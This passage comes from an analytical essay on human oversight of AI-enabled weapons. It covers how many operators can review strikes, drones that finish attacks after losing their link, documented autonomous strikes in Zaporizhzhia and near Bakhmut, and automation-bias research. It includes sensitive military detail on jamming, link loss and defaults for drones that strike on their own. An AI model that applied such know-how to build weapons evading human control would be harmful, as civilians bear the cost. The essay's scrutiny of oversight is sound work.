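The seven reviewers in the table would be busy 99% of the time. On the same assumptions, if that pace continued, the average wait would eventually approach three hours. An eighth reviewer would cut it to about six minutes. A commander who saw the three-hour wait might well conclude that human review is too slow for modern war, without realizing that the delay came from having one reviewer too few.

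### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Software can also reduce the work. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite and drone data, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. According to the study, the corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000.

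The comparison shows that far fewer people can produce a similar output, at least in an exercise. The corps did so in a series called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets. Nobody lived near those targets, and no enemy was trying to disguise them. Probasco was studying how the army built the software, and her comparison doesn't include rates of wrong attacks for either cell. She writes that the general who championed the project judged progress by the efficiency of targeting.

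Having fewer staff doesn't necessarily make review worse. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said that before such software his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven mainly removes the data gathering, a small cell could give each target as much thought as a large one did. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it supports this by describing the interface and doesn't measure the judgements. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. The software has improved since then, but a newer test of that kind is needed to support a claim about quality, preferably one that also counts how many of the machine's mistakes the analysts catch.

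The army's goal would leave less time for each decision. According to Probasco, its leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing but make these decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference she reported was in staff. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, made a smaller claim, and it was about planning, not targeting. He said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which was relaying a report in The Economist.

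### How many drones can one person supervise?

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The paper studied one commander in a virtual-reality headset directing a swarm of small ground robots and drones at a mock town on a U.S. Army base in November 2021, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Body sensors and software estimated the commander's workload every few seconds, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload.

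The result is impressive, but it concerns directing vehicles rather than judging attacks. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software assigned the vehicles. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. Printed tags stood in for hostile fighters and civilians, and the robots identified each tag from a table, so nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped to build the system. They also worked with colleagues. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account from the same programme, lists five human roles, including a swarm health engineer and field support staff.

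The commanders' difficulties are a better guide to human approval of attacks than their average workload. One commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't rely on the automatic assignment and had to keep picking vehicles one by one. Once, a wrong choice could have endangered the safety crew. A commander who had to approve each attack would be in that position all the time.

Operators can handle far fewer vehicles in experiments that require attention to each one. When 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets, they performed significantly worse and had a significantly weaker grasp of the situation with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Their performance dropped once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that counting the time drones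 spend waiting for their operator cut the predicted number per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% when the operator stepped in only for exceptions. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation, a delay that the queueing formula above leaves out.

Large, sudden increases in swarm size can also make operators less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The task is artificial, since software could flag a missing drone, but a real swarm may also grow suddenly when another unit's drones join it. Hunt and colleagues think setting one maximum swarm size for every task is impractical.

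The number of drones one person can oversee is easier to work out for a particular task. If each drone proposes one attack an hour and each review takes two minutes, one person can review attacks for at most 30 drones, or 21 if reviews are to take up no more than 70% of their time. If each review takes ten minutes, the 70% limit allows only four drones. One person running 100 drones can carefully review each attack only if the drones rarely propose attacks.

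Operators of counter-drone guns can face short warning and many targets at once. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and comes into view a kilometre away arrives in about 33 seconds, which is enough time for an operator to look at it. If twenty arrive together, the operator has less than two seconds for each. The operator could approve fire against the whole group, which may be reasonable if no friendly aircraft are nearby, but could easily miss a friendly drone flying home among them.

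In July 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps selected one such gun, Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and aims itself, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. A person can still approve every shot, so the amount of oversight will depend on how the marines set it up. On the attacking side, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it was developing software to let one operator control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reported that in a trial in Oklahoma, software from the American company Shield AI reassigned targets among drones in flight without human help.

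Some forces have a person choose only the area and let the machine choose the targets within it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine killed at least two soldiers in 2024 whom no person had picked out. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone did the same to a target in 2026, using a map that a person had drawn. Choosing an area takes one decision however many drones fly into it, which solves the staffing problem but means that nobody reviews the individual attacks.

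### Does a faster enemy force everyone to drop human approval?

More than 100 experts in AI and robotics warned the United Nations in 2017 that autonomous weapons could bring war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* But an opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on full human control "guarantees we lose" if the enemy lets machines decide, because the enemy would then act many times faster.

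The article's best evidence comes from cyberattacks. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it fell from a year around 2021 to less than a day in 2026. A defender who takes a week to approve a repair will be too late. But a bad repair can be undone, unlike a strike on the wrong house. The article accounts for this difference by proposing separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions. It also limits its case to a specific class of decisions and recommends that people make most of the others, so its claim about certain defeat is much broader than its argument.

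Human review is too slow only if it takes up a large part of the time between finding a target and hitting it, and if the time saved by skipping it would change the outcome. Suppose an army needs two and a half hours to find a fuel depot, plan the strike and fly the missile there. Ten minutes of review adds about 7% to that time. If AI cuts everything else to ten minutes, review will take up half of the total and look like the obvious step to remove, even though hitting the depot ten minutes sooner gains the army almost nothing.

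The argument also tends to conflate attack with defence. An enemy who launches missiles without human approval may force a ship to shoot them down without human approval, but that is no reason to stop reviewing strikes on the enemy's barracks. A fast enemy can make some offensive strikes urgent too, especially those on launchers that are about to fire, but these are a small part of a list of 1,000 targets.

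The Cipher Brief article is more convincing when it criticizes rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves whatever the machine proposes slows the attack down and adds almost no safety. The article recommends either giving the reviewer a real task, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admitting that the machine is making the decision and designing the controls accordingly. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, has the opposite worry but takes a similar view of such approvals. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told a congressional hearing in September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a mistake in time.

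The speed of the decision determines the outcome against weapons already on their way, such as missiles, shells and massed drones, but it hardly matters for attacks on bridges, depots, headquarters and most other buildings. A surprise attack may need to hit hundreds of these targets at once, which requires fast weapons and good coordination, but people can decide on the targets days earlier and check them again before launch.

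Moving targets, such as mobile launchers, vehicles and troops, are the difficult ones to review in time. A launcher that drives off five minutes after firing will escape if the review takes ten minutes, but not if it takes two. It will also escape if a two-minute review starts only after the target has waited an hour and a half in a queue behind fixed targets. An army that wants to hit launchers should first keep some reviewers free and move launchers to the front of the queue, which reduces safety far less than ending human approval for every target.

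## What happens when the supervisor loses contact with the weapon?

An operator who has had enough time to judge an attack still needs a way to tell the weapon to stop. Most drones rely on a radio link for this, and in Ukraine both armies work hard to break each other's links. Without the link, the operator can't see what the weapon is about to hit or call it off. The weapon's behavior then depends on how its engineers programmed it to respond when no signal arrives.

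### Why links fail close to the target

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses. It works if the noise drowns out the operator's signal at the drone's receiver, and in open air the strength of both falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the operator's commands. Armies put jammers next to what they want to protect, so the link tends to fail on the final approach, when the operator's ability to call off the strike matters most.

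A jammer close to the drone can also leave an operator watching an attack that they cannot abort. It can block the commands sent to the drone while being too far from the operator to block the video coming back. Engineers can partly compensate, because an abort command contains much less data than video and is easier to protect against noise.

Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block radio signals. On flat ground, an operator with a two-metre antenna can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 47 kilometres away. If the drone descends to five metres, that limit falls to about 15 kilometres. A drone can therefore lose its link by diving at its target.

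A satellite link avoids terrain problems but adds delay. The video and the returning command together take about half a second to travel via a satellite in geostationary orbit. If the operator takes another half second to react, a drone diving at 50 metres a second travels 50 metres between a child appearing on camera and the abort command arriving.

### Drones that finish the attack by themselves

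Engineers responded to jamming with software that steers the last part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone software that manufacturers can fit to many kinds of drone to recognise targets, navigate and make the final approach. Typically, the operator flies the drone toward the front, sees a vehicle on the video and marks it. The software then follows the vehicle in the image and steers toward it, even if the link drops. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone doing this in video that Russian forces intercepted. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone as saying that it also strikes by itself after an operator has chosen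 the target.

The military benefit is large. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, found that drones with such software often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine (Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, 2025). According to Trench Art, Ukraine began using such software on a large scale in short-range quadcopters in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

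A drone locked on to a target that a person chose differs from one that searches for a category of target, though neither has an operator at the moment of impact. Suppose a locked-on drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from a truck. For the last 20 seconds, nobody can react if the truck pulls up beside a bus, or if the software mistakenly switches to a different vehicle when the truck passes behind a tree. But a person did look at that truck and decide to attack it. If a drone searches an area for trucks by itself, nobody has looked at the truck or the street around it, and the operator cannot veto the attack after launch.

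A drone that locks onto a target can have nearly the same hardware as one that searches for targets, so a software update may be enough to turn the first into the second. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, however, describes full autonomy in Ukraine as rare and says most of the software is used for final guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance.

Under a 2012 US Department of Defense policy, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The Department dropped this explicit rule in 2023. The practical change may be small, because the Department's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to start searching for targets when its link fails would count as autonomous,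 and in most cases senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before it entered service.

### Five possible defaults

A drone that loses its link might first climb to try to restore it. If that fails, its designers have five main options.

| Default on a lost link | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | The attack fails, and the drone must save enough battery to fly home | Low, unless it crashes on the way with its warhead |
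| Land | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone and its data | An unexploded warhead lies where anyone may find it |
| Self-destruct | The army loses both the attack and the drone | Low over a field, serious over a street |
| Continue to the chosen target | Very little | Nobody can react to people who arrive after the last picture |
| Search for another target | Least of all, since the drone may hit something even if the first target has left | Highest, since no person has seen the target or its surroundings |

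The enemy decides when most of these defaults take effect, because it runs the jammers. If drones abandon their attack when they lose their link, a jammer becomes a cheap and complete defence. If they start searching for targets instead, jamming leaves an unsupervised weapon above the place the jammer was meant to protect, which may be a city.

A drone that abandons its attack whenever it loses its link has the same effect as a reviewer who vetoes every attack. In the earlier model this means d = f = 1, so abandoning attacks prevents more harm than it causes if e·H > (1−e)·L. If one attack in ten is wrong, this requires a wrong attack to be more than nine times as bad as the loss of a correct one, or more than 99 times as bad if one in a hundred is wrong.

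Those ratios are high but not absurd, because L can be very small. The Cipher Brief puts the price of an attack drone at as little as $400. If Bondar's figures are right, an army that gave up the new software would use about seven more drones per target, which would cost about $2,800 at that price. That is almost nothing compared with the death of a family. But L also includes whatever the spared target does next, and a howitzer shelling a town may kill another family within the hour.

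For a locked-on drone, e should be lower because a person has just checked the target, which strengthens the case for continuing. That case weakens as more time passes since the operator last saw the target. A sensible default might let the drone continue for 20 seconds after losing its link, then make it steer into open ground. Letting it search for another target is much harder to justify anywhere civilians may be present. The Department of Defense allows such trade-offs. It wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to an acceptable level, and notes that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

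### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that no operator had been connected to that drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

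Ukrainian investigators believe that the operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular gas station. The developers had trained its software to recognise propane tanks, and on the last stretch it was supposed to find one and steer the drone into it. But the drone failed to get around a building, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

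Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, lists the evidence that nobody was in control. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The data were unencrypted, so the experts could examine the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of object it would attack.

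The missing antennas are the best evidence, because a drone without a receiver can't get an abort command, whatever its software does. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would also have no antenna, but it would carry a spool of cable, which neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions. The radio silence is weaker evidence, since a drone can receive commands without transmitting. The computer shows little without the code, because the same module could guide a drone to a target a person had marked.

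The findings come from Ukrainian officials, who represent a party to the war, and from experts and investigators who examined the wreckage. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. It is unclear whether the software had found a propane tank before the crash. If it had not, the deaths resulted from bad navigation, and the strike is not evidence that the software mistakes people for targets.

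The drone may not even count as autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but by the investigators' account they also selected one gas station. Under the American definition, the tanks at a single station might count as a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. That depends on whether the software could have attacked a tank somewhere else, and nobody has reported whether it could.

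### What an abort option adds

An operator with live video might have steered the drone around the building in Zaporizhzhia, but it would then have hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. The power to call off a strike protects civilians only if the person who holds it wants to protect them, and whoever launched this drone had chosen to attack a gas station in a city.

An abort option is much more useful to an operator who wants to protect civilians. Suppose two loitering munitions dive at what looks like an attack boat, and ten seconds before impact the crew start hauling in fishing nets. If the first munition has a working link and accepts an abort command, its operator can send it into the sea. If the second has no antenna, like the drones in Zaporizhzhia, the crew will die unless the munition's software recognises the nets. But without a link, the second munition also can't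 be jammed, gives off no signal for the enemy to detect, and needs no operator within radio range.

A munition may be designed to attack unless it is told to stop, or to attack only while it keeps receiving a go-ahead signal. An army can say that either design has an abort option, but only the second will stop the attack if the link fails.

Under the American definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that attacks by default and can receive an abort only by radio would not qualify as operator-supervised where the enemy can jam the signal.

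### The test near Bakhmut

In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, drones attacked without a link to their operators, as planned. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist, which published his account in June 2026. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). In that mode they searched for targets and attacked them. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

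Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a reason to advertise what they can do. But he was also admitting to something Ukraine's rules forbid, which makes his story somewhat more believable. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the test. Other officials at the press event where he spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

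If the account is right, this is a much clearer case of autonomous killing than the one in Zaporizhzhia. People chose an area, and the software chose everyone and everything that the drones attacked inside it. The results were not especially good. Ten drones for two soldiers and a truck is more than three per target, while Bondar's figure for drones with AI guidance is one or two. One test is too small for a proper comparison, but Tom's Hardware reports that an academic who spoke to New Scientist took it as a sign that keeping people in the loop is more effective militarily.

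### Why nobody can check afterwards

The pilots who flew over the area near Bakhmut saw bodies and a truck, but they could not see what the ten drones had detected. One of the soldiers might already have been wounded or had his hands up. Some of the drones may have hit the same truck, and others may have attacked a tree stump or crashed without finding anything. Without video from the attack, the Ukrainians could not tell whether the drones had attacked the right targets or missed any that were there.

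When a drone has a link, the operator's equipment can record video until impact. Without a link, the only record is on board, and the warhead usually destroys it. Small Wars Journal points out that without operator logs and video, it is hard to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible, and easier for an army to deny a violation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that once a drone is out of contact, only what people entered before launch can count toward their liability.

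Losing contact also makes the next attack more dangerous, because developers can't correct mistakes they never see. The error rate e from the earlier model stays what it was on the test range. The Department of Defense requires technology that its personnel can audit, and provides for collecting data after a weapon's initial operational tests. A drone that explodes out of contact provides that data only if it carries a recorder that survives or another drone films the attack from a distance.

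Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, so Ukrainian experts could study their computers. They may have learned more about the weapon than its Russian developers did. But duds are a poor sample because they are the drones that didn't work, and the stored code shows what a drone was looking for but not necessarily what it found.

### Fibre-optic cables and limits set before launch

A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone solves the jamming problem. The operator keeps video and control until impact, and the video can be saved for review. StrategyPage's *Winning* (April 2026) reported that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's used such cables.

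The cable also restricts what the drone can do. According to Robotics Press' *Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Defeat Electronic Warfare as Russia Deploys Jam-Proof Strike Systems*, the Russian KVN drone has a range of 10 to 15 kilometres, flies for 20 to 30 minutes and costs $800 to $1,500, and the drag of the cable makes it less manoeuvrable. That is good enough for attacks near the front, where an army that can use a cable has little excuse for sending a drone that searches by itself. But a cable is unsuitable for a munition that circles for hours far behind enemy lines. Each cabled drone also needs somebody to watch its video, so cables don't reduce the shortage of reviewers.

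Where a weapon can't keep a link to its operator, users can still limit how long and how far it searches. American policy allows a weapon that reaches those limits to request further input from its operator, but without a link it can't do so and has to end the attack.

Tight limits on search area and time greatly reduce how many people the weapon might come across. A munition that searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours covers 50 times the area for 54 times as long as one that searches two square kilometres for ten minutes. If people and vehicles pass through evenly, it has about 2,700 times as many chances to encounter something it should not attack. A short search also keeps the commander's last look at the area fairly recent. But the limits don't make the software better at telling a tractor from a tank, and they work only if the weapon can determine its position, which is harder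 when the enemy also jams satellite navigation.

Where the weapon searches matters more than how large the area is. It may be safe enough to let it search a few hundred metres of trench without a link if civilians left months ago. In Zaporizhzhia the intended area was only the size of a gas station, and the three people died beside it.

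## Why do people trust the machine too much or too little?

An operator with plenty of time and a working link may still let a wrong attack go ahead because the machine proposed it. On the Red Sea destroyer, for example, the operator might see fishing nets on a boat that the software has labelled hostile, assume the software is right, and approve the strike. Psychologists call this an error of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. An error of omission is when a person overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it. If the software usually warns of civilian boats near a target but fails to this time, the operator may not think to look for one.

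Both errors are forms of automation bias, and both lower d, which in the earlier model is the reviewer's chance of stopping a wrong attack. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. It mostly raises f, the rate of false vetoes.

### Early experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. The details here come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five related studies. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond and how. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters told these students that the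 aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a glance at a gauge would have exposed each mistake, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. In the earlier model's terms, their d was about 0.35. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about the design of modern cockpits.

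Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss two explanations for why people rely too much on machines. People may believe the machine is better than it is, or they may use its answer to save themselves the effort of checking. Skitka's results support the second explanation. Her students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so they underrated it but followed it anyway. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. An operator can therefore know a weapon's error rate and still not check its target.

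The aid did help on average. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They made about 11 fewer mistakes where the aid was right and about 6 more where it was wrong or silent, so the aid did more harm than good only if the added mistakes were nearly twice as bad as the ones avoided. With a weapon, the added mistakes could easily be far worse than that, if the aid's rare errors are the ones that kill civilians.

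When Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, the pairs made about as many errors. Two reviewers working independently, each with a 50% chance of catching a mistake, would together catch 75% of mistakes. The second student also had arithmetic to do, which may have distracted them, though second crew members in real control rooms have other work too. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, but explicitly warning students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed.

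In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied this question with a weapon, a Tomahawk cruise missile the U.S. Navy was developing that operators could redirect in flight. They had 64 engineering students use a paper sketch of a possible display to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. In one of each student's two trials, the display ranked three candidate missiles. Half the students had a piece of intelligence that the ranking didn't account for and that made its top choice wrong.

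The students decided faster with the ranking, and more of them chose the wrong missile when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. The comparison doesn't fully isolate automation bias, because weighing an extra piece of intelligence is harder than reading a chart, and some students might have chosen the wrong missile without any ranking. Cummings and Guerlain were also cautious about the cause, but they left recommendations out of the next prototype, which would find the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

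### What reliable automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the human part of the job harder. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurred. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse at taking over the less often they do it.

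Research from around 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Suppose a weapon proposes 50 attacks a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. On average, the operator sees one wrong proposal every 20 shifts. In the other 19, an operator who approves everything without looking gets the same results as one who checks every picture, with less effort. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

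Technical knowledge does not prevent people from trusting a machine too much. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's driver-assistance system and reported that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes his case and that of a driver who died in a Tesla the same year. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky.

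Skills and knowledge also fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced plant operator who has spent months only monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job is unusually difficult. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same understanding. On a warship, an operator who spent years classifying radar contacts before the software arrived may recognise an airliner's steady climb, while a replacement who has only approved the software's labels may not know what to look for.

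Operators who only monitor also lose situational awareness, the knowledge of what is going on around them and what it implies. Some of the plant operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The ship's crew in the earlier example had only about six and a half seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile. An operator who hasn't been following the traffic has to use that time to find out which aircraft are nearby instead of deciding whether to approve the shot.

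Bainbridge's most troubling point is that people supervising a machine that decides better than they do can't redo its calculation in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That may be enough to catch an obvious misreading of a picture, but not a mistake based on patterns in phone records or radar returns that no operator could assess by eye.

Forty years later, people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, make similar complaints. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising such systems wears down the abilities it requires. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users who receive repeated requests for permission stop paying attention to what they are permitting. Experienced programmers judge an agent by its stated plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.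 Most of this evidence comes from offices and hospitals, but an operator with a queue of proposed targets receives much the same stream of requests.

### Anchoring on a displayed confidence

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a habit called anchoring. In the research that Mitchell and her co-authors review, people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. If a targeting display puts the word "hostile" on the first image of a boat, the operator has no chance to judge the boat without that label.

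A percentage next to the label gives the operator a more precise anchor, but it can badly mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software correctly labels 97% of hostile boats and 97% of harmless ones, and that the screen shows "hostile, 97%". Of 1,000 boats in a strait where one in 50 is hostile, 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless. The software will label about 19 of the hostile boats and 29 of the harmless ones as hostile, so only about 40% of the boats it labels hostile actually are. An operator who starts from 97% and lowers the estimate to 85% after noticing some fishing nets will still approve the strike.

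Developers can avoid this error by calculating the percentage for the waters where the weapon will operate. To do that, they need to know what proportion of boats there are hostile, and the enemy has good reason to change or hide that proportion.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

People turn down good advice at least as readily as they accept bad advice. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with correct advice from an AI switched to it only about a third of the time. People also trust a machine less after they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Pride in a skill can matter too. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless the managers were there.

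Distrust can improve safety if it is selective. An operator who knows that the software confuses fishing boats with attack boats at dusk, and vetoes more of its proposals at that time, raises d more than f. General distrust is far less useful. An operator who vetoes 30% of all proposals at random has a d and an f of 0.3. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, these vetoes prevent more harm than they cause only if a wrong attack is more than 99 times as bad as a false veto. The same threshold applies to a drone that abandons every attack when it loses its link.

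Algorithm aversion can also kill civilians directly when a person ignores the machine's warning. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane. The earlier model leaves this out because its operator can only stop attacks, while in many air defences the operator can also start one.

Some tasks go better when people don't intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots let the computer fly during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual's instructions are to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. This is reasonable to ask of pilots for a few seconds, but less reasonable to ask of an air-defence crew on a watch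 that lasts for hours.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person had to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features partly or completely hidden.

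After giving a first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

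Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those with the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. On this reading, complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts are more discerning.

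The evidence for the upper end of this curve is weak. The 16% seems to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.9, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. At 0.9, the published coefficients imply a rate of about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

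Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer to follow it was not always automation bias. A better measure is how often changing an answer improved it. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, at least if they are unsure of themselves. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

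Participants followed the AI's advice slightly more often when it was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing, mainly if they already trusted AI in general. The advice was wrong equally often in both cases, so people relied more on advice that was no better. Outside the experiment, an extensively tested system usually deserves more trust.

### West Point cadets and civilians

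Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets came from a compulsory course and received a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main figures count different things, so they are easy to misread.

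| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, among all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
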